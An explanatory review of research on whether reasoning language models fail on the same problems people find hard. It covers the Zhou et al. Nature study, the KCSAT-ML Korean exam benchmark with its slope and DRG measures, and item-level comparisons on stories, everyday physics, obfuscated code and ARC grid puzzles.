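# Whether the errors of reasoning models track human-perceived difficulty

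## Reasoning models and the meanings of difficulty

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In this text, which can run to thousands of words, it tries an approach, checks it, and perhaps drops it for another. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. On that year's AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%, according to the company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

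A score like that measures how often a model fails, but not which problems it fails on. A model that scores 74% might miss the problems that most students miss, or it might miss a scattering of problems that includes some nearly every student solves. The score also doesn't show whether a user could have known beforehand which answers to distrust, and even a model that rarely fails can fail on problems where nobody thinks to check.

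### How training produces a reasoning model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the developer DeepSeek-AI, describes one training procedure in enough detail to follow. The procedure starts from a base model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The trainers use a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own marked block. They then pose questions whose answers a program can check, either mathematics problems with a single final result or programming tasks with tests that the code must pass.

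The model is trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for its own attempts and no worked solutions to copy. It writes 16 separate attempts at each question, and the checking program rewards each attempt for a correct answer and, with equal weight, for the right format. An attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we count only the reward for correctness (1 or 0), the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The training step then makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, with a limit on how far a single step may change the model. DeepSeek-AI repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each.

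If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question, whereas a single success among 16 attempts scores +3.87. Training therefore has the strongest effect on problems that the model solves only occasionally. No term in the reward depends on how hard people find a question. If model errors still track human difficulty, the match must come from elsewhere, presumably from the base model's training text, the choice of training questions, or the structure of the problems themselves.

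DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although nobody had told it to write at length, and its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers had capped each response at 32,768 tokens. When they doubled the cap, about four fifths of the way through training, both accuracy and length jumped. The model's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the public model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples and more reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the dominant recipe. They also report an unsettled debate about what the reinforcement learning adds, since some experiments suggest that it mainly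 makes the model reliably produce what the base model could already produce once in many tries.

The finished model writes a reasoning trace and then its answer. Users may see the full trace, a summary or neither; OpenAI chose to hide o1's raw trace and show a summary that the model writes. The developer or the user also sets a reasoning budget, the number of tokens or level of effort that the model may use on the trace. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy kept rising as the model used more computation on its trace, which is the commercial case for a large budget. Hu and colleagues cite work in which trace length reflected how closely a problem resembled the training data, so a long trace may not mean that the problem is hard.

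### What "difficult" can mean

Human difficulty also has several meanings, which do not always agree. Researchers can count how many people get a problem wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) does this with an exam that a whole population sits, which gives a cohort error rate for every question. Researchers can instead ask people to rate how hard a problem looks, or how likely an average person would be to fail at it. They can time people, as they do with long tasks in software and research. A problem also has a size, such as the number of digits in a sum or the number of moves in a puzzle. Size is convenient for experiments because measuring it requires no people and a program can increase it indefinitely.

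Adding fifty two-digit numbers would take most people several minutes, but hardly anyone would rate it as hard, because every step is something a schoolchild can do. If a careful person slips once in 200 additions, the chance of at least one slip in the 49 additions needed is 1 − 0.995⁴⁹, or about 22%. A model that fails on this sum has therefore failed on a problem that is easy by rating, moderately hard by error rate and long by the time it takes. All three descriptions are correct, so a claim that a model "fails on easy problems" means little until one knows which measure was used.

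Short problems that are hard are just as common. One multiple-choice question about the speed of light in a moving piece of glass takes up a few lines, but it scores 72 for difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100, which means that people would expect 72% of ordinary people to fail it. The scale comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that much of the later discussion starts from.

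The difficulty scale built by Zhou and colleagues shows how problem size and human difficulty can be connected. For addition, they considered features such as the number of digits and the number of carries, asked people how hard they expected sample problems to be, and kept the feature that best matched those expectations, which was the number of carries. For anagrams, it was the number of letters. They then fitted a curve that turned each feature into an expected failure rate. A three-letter anagram scores 18, a seven-letter one 50 and a sixteen-letter one 97. The scale therefore expresses people's expectations of difficulty as if they were error rates, and Zhou and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences on it.

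Some researchers want a notion of difficulty that does not depend on any particular group of people. For example, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the demands of each task against written rubrics. These ratings may well predict model performance better, but they are less suited to judging whether a user would have been surprised, because users base their expectations on people.

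### Difficulty concordance and the safe region

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model's errors become more frequent as human difficulty rises. A safe region is a range of low human difficulty in which the model makes practically no errors. The two are easy to confuse, but a model can have either without the other. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Errors on easy tasks | Errors on medium tasks | Errors on hard tasks | Difficulty concordance | Safe region |
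|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 20% | 90% | strong | easy tasks |
| B | 10% | 30% | 60% | fair | none |
| C | 0.1% | 40% | 15% | poor beyond the easy tasks | easy tasks |
| D | 15% | 15% | 15% | none | none |

Most people delegate to an assistant or a junior colleague by apparent difficulty, leaving easy work unchecked and giving harder work a second look. This policy works well with model A. With model B, the user is right that hard tasks go wrong more often, but still gets 100 wrong answers from every thousand easy tasks, none of them checked. Model C does fine on easy tasks, but outside its safe region the user checks the hard tasks when the medium ones need it more. The user can rely on the safe region to decide which tasks to leave unchecked, and on concordance to decide how to divide the checking among the rest.

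Correlation alone cannot show whether either exists. Model B's errors rise at every step, so their rank correlation with difficulty would be perfect, yet no part of its range is safe. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured concordance by how closely a model's successes resemble a step, with every answer right up to some level of difficulty and every answer wrong beyond it. If success declined along a smooth S-shaped curve, the measure would equal the curve's steepest slope. Word puzzles provide a real example of correlation without safety. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that what was harder for people was generally harder for models too, but the models missed the word "illicit" 98% of the time, although 84% of human solvers found it. The word appeared in only three puzzles, so the exact percentages deserve little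 weight.

### The search for a safe region

Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe region in 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were base models, and others had gone through instruction tuning or training on human feedback, which turn a text predictor into a chatbot. None was a reasoning model in the sense used here.

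The tasks came from five domains:

- 3,142 additions, of numbers up to 100 digits long
- 1,570 anagrams
- 2,341 questions asking for the largest city within a given distance of another
- about 1,500 science questions, from basic facts to graduate level
- 730 practical transformations of text, such as shortening the talks in a conference agenda and shifting the schedule to match

The models received each question in 15 natural phrasings and gave about 4.2 million responses in total. A scoring program classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, with avoidant covering refusals and replies that did not answer the question.

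As difficulty rose, correct answers became rarer in every model, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition. People's sense of difficulty was therefore a useful guide to where these models would do worse. But the models still made errors on easy problems, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty. The one exception that Zhou and colleagues report is GPT-4, which was almost perfect on the easier science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mostly on medium and hard problems, with no clear gain on easy ones. The instruction-tuned models were right more often than the raw ones but, by Zhou and colleagues' measure, were less concordant with human difficulty.

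The models were hardly more likely to avoid answering hard questions than easy ones. Early models often produced no usable answer, which made their failures obvious. Later models avoided answering less often, and GPT-4 almost never did, but plausible wrong answers took the place of much of this avoidance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in developers' aims, reflected in training data that favours difficult material and feedback that penalises hedging, though they did not test this conjecture.

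Zhou and colleagues checked whether awkward phrasing could explain the failures on easy items by breaking the results down by phrasing. A model may, for example, answer "3913 + 92 =" correctly but get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to wording than raw ones, but some sensitivity remained at all levels of difficulty, and some phrasings that worked well on hard items did worse on easy ones. Even if phrasing does cause a failure, users can't know beforehand which phrasing will work.

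A more serious reservation is that the lowest band of difficulty within a domain may not be easy in the ordinary sense. The people who calibrated the scale were mostly non-experts from an online recruitment platform, and they expected failure on many questions. The paper's three sample questions about cities, including one about the surroundings of Toronto, all have difficulty scores above 91 out of 100. The finding that no safe region exists is therefore weaker for geography than for anagrams, where the scale goes down to three-letter words.

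Errors on easy tasks would matter less if people caught them. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' outputs and asked whether each was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or whether they were unsure. Participants accepted wrong answers as correct too often for the combination of model and checker to count as safe, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check, by redoing a short sum or counting letters. On hard items, participants recognised the difficulty but still often accepted wrong answers. They were not specialists, and a chemist checking chemistry would presumably do better, but many people use chatbots precisely for subjects they do not know.

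### "Electroluminescence" and "yummy"

Zhou and colleagues noted that models with more sophisticated reasoning techniques might behave differently. However, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's press release for the study, stated that the same problems persisted in OpenAI's new o1. It also cited a 2022 remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for models might diminish over time.

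Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues present their evidence on o1 in an informal, undated addendum, which collects conversations with o1-preview, o1-mini and two models from other companies. In its best-known pair, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", a nineteen-letter anagram that would sit near the top of the difficulty scale, but answered "mummy" for "myyum". The correct answer is "yummy", since "mummy" has three m's and the puzzle has only two. The addendum gives similar pairs for o1-mini, which solved a very complicated text transformation and then got a much simpler one wrong. On tasks from the hardest 1%, both o1 models could reason for between 50 and more than 140 seconds and then give a wrong answer instead of responding that they could not solve the problem.

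Zhou and colleagues themselves call these "anecdotal examples". They were picked to show a success on a hard problem beside a failure on an easy one. One such pair is enough to refute the idea that a model which solves nineteen-letter anagrams never fails on five-letter ones. It cannot show whether o1-preview fails on one short anagram in five or one in five thousand, a difference that matters to anyone relying on the model. The same model might also have answered "yummy" on a second try, since chat services usually build some randomness into their replies. Both works are also dated. The *Nature* paper covers models up to 2023, the addendum covers the first reasoning models of 2024, and developers have since replaced all of them. An actual measurement would need many problems of known human difficulty, including enough easy ones to catch rare errors, and several runs on each.

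## Measuring the match on a national mathematics exam

KCSAT-ML, a benchmark from June 2026, includes a measure of human difficulty, which the anecdotes about o1 lacked. Its problems come from the mathematics section of South Korea's university entrance exam, which about half a million people take each year. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) describes the current format as 30 questions in 100 minutes, each worth two, three or four points. Some questions offer five options, and others require a whole number from 0 to 999. Test takers have strong reasons to try hard, so the share who get a question wrong is about as good a measure of human difficulty as researchers are likely to get.

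The benchmark contains 664 problems from the 2014 to 2025 exams. Official cohort error rates exist for 339 of them, and every comparison with students uses this core set. The researchers divided it into three tiers.

| Tier | Cohort error rate | Items | Multiple-choice in the original exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0–50% | 148 | 111 |
| Medium | 51–75% | 113 | 83 |
| Hard | 76–100% | 78 | 9 |

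The "easy" tier is defined loosely enough to include a question that 45% of applicants miss. The 325 problems without official error rates mostly come from the start of the exam, where the simplest questions are, and the core set contains no two-point questions. KCSAT-ML can therefore measure difficulty concordance from moderately easy questions upwards, but it leaves out most of the questions where a safe region is most likely to exist.

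### What reasoning changes

The models received each problem in Korean, as an image or, if they could not read images, as text extracted from it. In the condition without reasoning, they were prompted to give only the final answer. In the condition with reasoning, they could work through the problem first, often with a choice of reasoning budgets. Another language model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer matched the official one. Among runs where a simple rule could extract a whole-number answer, the rule and GPT-5 gave the same result 99.3% of the time.

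Across all models, accuracy without reasoning was 46% on easy items, 33% on medium ones and 25% on hard ones. With reasoning it was 83%, 70% and 59%. The researchers report that the gains peak at moderate difficulty, but they differ little across the three tiers, at 37, 37 and 33 points. The models also wrote more on questions that more students had missed, with a correlation of 0.59 between token count and cohort error rate.

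With reasoning on, the models still made more errors on items that people found harder, but the link was weaker. The researchers averaged accuracy on each item over all models. The cohort error rate explained 27% of the variation in this average between items without reasoning and 18% with it. Most of the variation was unexplained in both cases, so a student's sense of which questions are hard gives only a rough idea of where the models go wrong.

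The cohort error rate explains variation in accuracy that the other available properties of the questions do not. In a second analysis, the researchers predicted accuracy from five properties together: cohort error rate, points, subject, question length and presence of a figure. They then removed one property at a time to see how much less the rest explained. Removing the cohort error rate reduced explained variance the most, by 8 percentage points without reasoning and 11 with it. Removing the points made almost no difference once reasoning was on. Human difficulty on its own explains less about accuracy with reasoning than without it, but the other four properties are less able to account for the part it does explain.

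*RIDE* (2025) also reports a looser match, using a different measure of difficulty. Its researchers grouped 35 models' answers to 2,000 mathematics questions by the Art of Problem Solving difficulty scale, which rates competition problems from a human point of view. The models' accuracy deviated from the order of the ratings. Some of the mismatch may come from the ratings themselves, because such ratings are estimates and researchers now also use language models to assign them.

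In three model families, reasoning also led to wrong answers on 2.0% to 5.4% of the 204 easier items, or 4 to 11 questions per family, that the models had answered correctly without it. On one question from 2019 that 38% of students missed, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct answer, 4, after 576 tokens. With more reasoning, it wrote 3,000 to 4,000 tokens and got the question wrong in all five runs. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but the error was not limited to a single unlucky run. Losses of this size hardly affect the score, given the overall gain of 37 points on easy items, but they matter more to a user who assumes that extra reasoning can only help.

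### Slope and intercept

An average over all models can hide large differences between them. To compare one model with the students, the researchers plotted each question by its cohort error rate on the horizontal axis and the model's error rate on the vertical axis, then fitted a straight line:

model error = intercept + slope × cohort error

A model that failed exactly as often as the students on every question would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slope measures difficulty concordance as the rise in the model's error rate for each additional point in the students' error rate. The intercept is the error rate the line predicts for a question no student misses, so it is relevant to whether a safe region could exist.

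Suppose a model has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 10%. The line predicts an error rate of 26% on a question that 20% of students miss, and 74% on a question that 80% miss. Like model B in the previous section, this model has concordance but no safe region.

The researchers describe three regimes. In the "no-reasoning" regime, a weak model that must answer at once gets almost every question wrong, and its line is high and fairly flat. In the "human-aligned" regime, the slope is near 1 and models make more errors than the students. Weak models enter this regime when they reason, and some of the strongest are already in it without reasoning. With reasoning on, the strongest models move into the "below-cohort" regime, where the slope is under 0.4 and they make fewer errors than the students.

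| Model | Slope without reasoning | Slope with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X Seed Omni 8B | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The boundaries are loose, since the same slope, 0.63, appears in the table as one weak model's starting value and another's final value. Gemini 3 Pro's first value is of little use because the model often responded with something like a refusal when told not to think.

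Still, the slopes of weak and strong models clearly move in opposite directions with reasoning. Reasoning probably helps a weak model solve the easier questions but not the hard ones, which makes its failures look more like a student's. A strong model's slope likely flattens because reasoning lets it solve most of the hard questions too, so it fails on fewer of them.

The published intercepts are harder to use. For Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, the slope of 0.01 and intercept of −3.8 imply a negative error rate no matter what percentage of students missed the question, although the model got about 2% of the questions wrong. An ordinary least-squares line passes through the average of its data, so it cannot be negative everywhere when none of the data are negative. GPT-5.1's line, with an intercept of −9.4, is negative for every question that fewer than 67% of students missed. The intercepts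 therefore cannot be predicted error rates on easy questions, and they are not evidence for a safe region.

### A measure of where the gains fall

The slope describes a model in only one condition, so the researchers introduced Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG) to describe what changes when reasoning is switched on. DRG builds on the sub-cohort fraction (SCF), the share of questions in a tier on which the model's error rate is higher than the students'. If a model has a higher error rate than the students on 39 of the 78 hard items, its SCF for that tier is 0.50.

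The standard the model has to meet varies from question to question. A model that succeeds in one run out of five does better than the students on a question that 90% of them miss, but much worse than them on a question that 30% miss. The hard-item fraction thus measures something different from accuracy, and a model can have a low fraction while getting most hard questions wrong.

DRG compares how far the fraction falls in the hard and easy tiers when reasoning is first switched on:

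DRG = (hard SCF without reasoning − hard SCF with reasoning) − (easy SCF without reasoning − easy SCF with reasoning)

In an invented example, model P's hard-item fraction falls from 0.90 to 0.30 and its easy-item fraction falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The falls are 0.60 and 0.40, so DRG is 0.20, or +20 points. A second invented model, Q, has the same DRG from different fractions.

| Model | Hard SCF, without → with reasoning | Easy SCF, without → with reasoning | DRG | Tier with the larger remaining gap |
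|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 → 0.30 | 0.80 → 0.40 | +20 | easy |
| Q | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.40 → 0.20 | +20 | hard |

A positive DRG means that reasoning closed the gap to the students mainly on hard items. The paper introduces DRG to find out whether a model's mistakes concentrate on the items people found hard or on those they found easy, but the formula does not measure this. The remaining mistakes may be anywhere, as P and Q show. After reasoning, P still does worse than the students on 40% of the easy items, about 59 questions, where a user would not expect it to fail.

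DRG can be rearranged as the hard fraction minus the easy fraction before reasoning, minus the same difference afterwards. A positive value therefore means that the balance of underperformance has shifted towards the easy items. A high DRG can be undesirable if you want errors to stay where people expect them.

The researchers' own cross-check supports the same conclusion. In 17 families where the condition without reasoning was a plain demand for the answer, DRG had a correlation of −0.81 with the change in slope. The errors of the families with the highest DRG tended to become less tied to human difficulty. The researchers take this as support for the metric. DRG probably is a good measure of where reasoning helps, but it is a poor measure of concordance.

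Actual DRG values in the 22 families range from about −7 to +30 points. At their highest effort settings, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 score nearly the same, 93.2% and 94.1%, but their DRG values are +18.0 and −4.0. This pair illustrates the claim that equal accuracy can come from different gains. But both belong to a group of five families for which the researchers used the vendor's lowest reasoning setting as the starting point, and in that group DRG was unrelated to the change in slope (correlation −0.02). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are further apart, with DRG values of −4.0 and +24.3. The researchers call their accuracy comparable, but the models score 32% and 49% with full reasoning, so they are not matched on accuracy.

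### When almost no errors are left

Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting got 99.4% of the core set right, missing about two of its 339 questions. If those errors were random, both would land in the hard tier about 5% of the time and both in the easy tier about 19% of the time. Neither outcome would be strong evidence of a pattern, so two errors are too few to show whether the model tends to fail on the same questions as people.

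The slope has the same weakness. It equals the correlation between model error and cohort error, multiplied by the spread of the model's error rates and divided by the spread of the cohort's. As a model approaches perfect accuracy, its error rates hardly vary and the slope shrinks towards zero, regardless of where the remaining errors fall. A model without errors has a slope of exactly zero, and so does model D from the previous section, which fails equally often at every level of difficulty. The slope therefore means little without the accuracy, since it can be the same for a model that is safe throughout the tested range and one that is safe nowhere in it.

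This ceiling effect makes it hard to interpret the flattened lines of the strongest models. It could also account for part of the fall in explained variance from 27% to 18%, since the scores of models near the ceiling barely vary between items. The strongest models in KCSAT-ML date from late 2025, and newer ones will probably make even fewer errors on school mathematics.

Perfect accuracy on the easy tier would not establish a safe region either. A model that got all 148 easy items right could still have a true error rate as high as 2% on questions of that kind, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers did five runs for 76 combinations of model and budget. Repeating the same items shows how stable a model is on them, but it cannot reveal rare failures on other items.

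### Students and models under different conditions

The students and the models took slightly different exams. The researchers turned the 203 multiple-choice items in the core set into short-answer questions to stop models from guessing among options, but the students' error rates come from the original format. Suppose half of the students can solve a five-option question and the rest guess at random. A fifth of the guessers will be right, so the students' error rate is 40% instead of 50%. A model that solves the short-answer version 55% of the time has an error rate of 45%, so it counts as worse than the students even though it solves the problem more reliably.

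This handicap falls mostly on the easy tier, where three quarters of the questions were originally multiple-choice, compared with 9 of the 78 hard ones. It can make models look worse than people on easy questions for reasons other than their reasoning ability. On the 136 items that were originally short-answer, accuracy with reasoning fell from 85% on the easy tier to 78% on the middle tier and 59% on the hard tier, so the decline with difficulty does not depend on the change of format. DRG values from these items correlated at 0.72 with those from the full core set, which is high enough to support the overall pattern, but the ranking of individual families could change.

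"Without reasoning" also means different things in different families. For some models, the researchers raised an effort setting or switched on a reasoning mode, and for others they changed only the prompt. In eight of the 22 families with a DRG value, they switched reasoning on by replacing the model with a separately trained version. When they instead kept the original version and let it write out a solution, five of the eight stayed in the same DRG class, but the DRG of the Korean model Kanana-2 went from +0.8 to −16.6.

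Some models still reasoned when asked for an immediate answer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote an average of 1,839 tokens per question, and o4-mini scored 73% at its low effort setting. For models like these, the comparison is between less and more reasoning, including on the question from 2019 that GPT-OSS-120B got wrong after reasoning longer.

Finally, every item in KCSAT-ML is public, and models may have seen worked solutions in training. The researchers found no advantage on exams from before the models' training cutoffs, and they point out that a model that had memorised the answers would not need to reason to produce them. They accept that a model could have memorised a solution method that only appears when it writes at length. If the most notorious hard questions attract the most published solutions, such memorisation would flatten the slope.

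To test models on questions they could not have seen, Pyeon and colleagues transcribed all 46 questions of the 2026 exam within two hours of their release and gave them to 24 models that predated the exam. They kept the original answer format and included two-point questions, which KCSAT-ML's core set lacks. On average, the models earned between 93% and 97% of the available marks on two- and three-point questions, but only 71% on four-point questions. Difficulty concordance therefore also appears on unseen questions, although the points reflect the examiners' judgement rather than how many students answered incorrectly.

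An average loss of 3% to 7% on the easier questions is still far too high for a safe region, but the 24 models include some weak ones, and the main analysis left out the diagrams that appear in 8 of the 46 questions. A model could fail a question because the diagram is missing, even if the question is easy for anyone who can see the diagram. The best models in the study made no errors to analyze. GPT-5's score rose from 82.6 to 100 when Pyeon and colleagues raised its reasoning effort.

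## Comparing human and model errors in code, logic and puzzles

On school mathematics, the strongest models now make too few errors to compare with those of students. Four studies from 2026 compare models and people item by item on tasks where the models still made enough errors: short stories with a gap in the middle, everyday physical events, deliberately hard-to-read code, and puzzles made of coloured grids. Agreement between models and people ranges from strong to almost none, but the studies differ so much in design that their correlations are not directly comparable.

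### Stories and everyday events

Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation when the facts do not settle which one is true. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested it with 160 items. Each item gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with his colleagues having to pretend that something was part of the act. The correct explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

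Each of the 120 participants answered 40 items, and about 30 people saw each item. Participants chose correctly 78.8% of the time. Seven reasoning models and one ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, scored between 82.5% and 89.4%.

People and models mostly had trouble with the same stories. After Arthur adjusted for item length, the share of models that got an item right had a correlation of 0.668 with the share of people who did. People were right 48.7% of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6% of the time on items that at least three quarters got right. The gap is similar for DeepSeek-R1 alone, as people were right 47.8% of the time on the items it missed and 82.5% of the time on the rest. R1 missed only 17 items, so the 47.8% figure is rough.

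With two options, 48.7% is about chance, so people as a group did not favour the official answer on the items that most models failed. These items may simply be hard, but some of the official answers may also be doubtful. Crowd workers wrote the explanations, other workers made slight edits to produce wrong versions, and a filter then kept the pairs that an older language model was least able to tell apart. This filter could easily favour pairs in which the "wrong" explanation is almost as good as the right one. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models did not just recall answers, which seems fair. But doubtful labels would also produce shared errors, even if the models shared no weakness in reasoning.

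Arthur also compared the length of the reasoning traces with the time people took. Adjusted for item length, the correlations for the reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote out its steps only because the prompt told it to, reached 0.20, and R1's 0.33 was not significantly higher. Noise in single runs partly explains the low correlations. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B with some randomness allowed, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

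Extra reasoning helped mainly on the stories people found hard. On the hardest third, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 53.8% at low effort to 69.2% at high effort, while its overall accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%. This resembles the flattened slopes of the strong models in KCSAT-ML.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 models with 433 questions about everyday events. Each question offers two ways to fill a blank, as in "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali." People were right 71% of the time, and their accuracy varied widely between the eleven categories. The table gives eight of these categories, with results for Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched the human answers. The last column is the model's internal score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one, so a negative number means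 the wrong option scored higher.

| Type of question | Human accuracy | Gemma 4 12B's lean towards the right option |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | +15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | +12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | +2.7 |
| Front, behind, left and right, with a distant place | 75% | +4.5 |
| An action leaves an object where it was | 70% | −1.0 |
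| Front, behind, left and right, with a nearby object | 67% | +1.3 |
| Compass directions, with a distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, with a nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

Across all eleven categories, each in two question formats, the correlation is 0.89. Four of the model's averages are too uncertain to tell whether the model leaned either way, but the overall order is close to the human one. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern.

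However, nearly all of these models answered without a reasoning trace, and Gemma 4 12B got only 61% of the questions right. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%. Their answers matched people's less well because they avoided many of the common human errors. The close match in the table is therefore evidence about ordinary language models. The result for R1 suggests that a reasoning model can avoid such errors even on questions designed to provoke them.

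### Code and grid puzzles

Agreement is weaker on code. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, used obfuscation, which makes a program harder to follow without changing what it does. They took 20 short functions from an earlier study in which 50 computer science students predicted the functions' output. Each function comes in five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with its steps scattered so that their order is hard to trace, and one that combines renaming with scattered steps. The students were right 40% of the time on the originals and 31% on the combined version.

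Le and colleagues gave the same tasks to seven small models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For the four reasoning models, per-task accuracy correlated with the students' accuracy at 0.30 to 0.47. For the three models with only instruction or coding training, the correlations were 0.02 to 0.10, indistinguishable from zero. When the students were split into beginners, intermediates and experts, the reasoning models' average correlation with each group was between about 0.24 and 0.30, and no group was clearly a better match.

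Two of the four reasoning models got few answers right, about 5% for Qwen3-0.6B and between 3% and 6% for Phi-4 Mini, yet Phi-4 Mini has the highest correlation of all. Its failures also depended heavily on the prompt. It got nothing right when Le and colleagues asked only for the output, but it got 65% of the original functions right when the prompt included a worked example and an instruction to go line by line.

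The accuracy figures pool 21 prompts, some of which limit response length, in one case to 50 tokens. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens on the longer computations would appear to share the students' difficulties. The published p-values are consistent with a sample of roughly 100 independent tasks, but the effective sample is smaller because the tasks are five versions each of 20 functions, and a function that is hard in one version is likely to be hard in the others.

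Low accuracy alone does not explain the contrast between the two groups of models, because the instruction and coding models also had low accuracy, at 9% to 23%, yet showed no correlation. Reasoning training may therefore make small models' errors track human difficulty more closely, but seven models and 20 functions are thin evidence, and they provide little information about much larger models.

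LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tested stronger reasoning models on far more tasks. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, filling in every cell of the answer. The human answers come from more than 1,700 people. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B attempted each of 400 puzzles ten times, the latter at three effort settings.

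People solved about 60% of the puzzles on their first attempt. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81%, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 72%, 51% and 25% at high, medium and low effort. Yet all four configurations had similar correlations with human success on each puzzle, between 0.30 and 0.34. Their correlations with one another were higher, from 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four configurations are GPT-OSS-120B at different effort levels, which inflates the upper end of that range, but even the lowest correlation between configurations is well above the highest correlation with people.

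The word-puzzle study that included "illicit" also found that models agreed with one another more than with people. If this holds generally, a second model is a less independent checker than a person, because it will often fail on the same puzzles as the first.

### Why the correlations differ

| Task | Human accuracy | Model accuracy | Correlation between human and model results |
|---|---|---|---|
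| Stories | 79% | 83–89% | 0.67 for eight models combined, 0.53 for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Everyday events | 71% | 61% for Gemma 4 12B | 0.89 between categories, weaker between questions |
| Obfuscated code | 31–40% | 3–64% | 0.30–0.47 for reasoning models, 0.02–0.10 for others |
| Grid puzzles | 60% | 25–81% | 0.30–0.34 |

Some of these differences come from averaging. A single model's answer to a story is either right or wrong, which is a crude measure of the story's difficulty for that model. The average of eight models is smoother and correlates better with human accuracy than R1's answers do. Averaging over whole categories removes even more of the variation between questions, so 0.89 for everyday events does not mean that the model's failures match people's question by question. Within a category, Studdiford and Lupyan found only moderate agreement.

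Noise in the human data pulls correlations down. Suppose researchers repeated a study with new participants. The correlation between the old and new human scores is the reliability of those scores, and the same can be done for a model by running it again. The correlation they observe is then roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliability is 0.5 for the human scores and 0.9 for the model's, the measured correlation will be about 0.40. The obfuscated-code data are probably noisy in this way. The percentages Le and colleagues report are consistent with about 600 student answers in all, or six for each version of each function. With six answers, a task's measured accuracy is typically off by around 20 percentage points. The story items had about 30 answers each and the everyday questions about 18,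 so their human scores are less noisy. The true agreement on code could therefore be higher than the measured 0.30 to 0.47, although the problems with the prompts may mean it is lower.

People also fail for reasons that have little to do with the puzzle's rule. In the ARC data, about 16% of the distinct wrong grids were within a cell or two of the right answer, copied from a grid on the screen, or blank. Many near misses look like misclicks, and the copies and blanks may come from people who gave up. A model does not misclick, so such failures weaken the match between human and model errors unless the same puzzles are also hard for the model.

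The correlation also depends on which items a study uses. Studdiford and Lupyan included many questions in which an action has no effect, and these produce large, predictable differences in accuracy. A study whose items were all about equally hard for people would find a lower correlation even if the underlying relationship were the same, because there would be less variation in difficulty to compare with the model's errors.

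Model accuracy has a less regular effect on how closely models' errors match people's, even apart from the ceiling effect in KCSAT-ML. On everyday events, the most accurate models match people less well, but on the grid puzzles the correlation hardly changes between 25% and 81% accuracy.

### The same item or the same mistake

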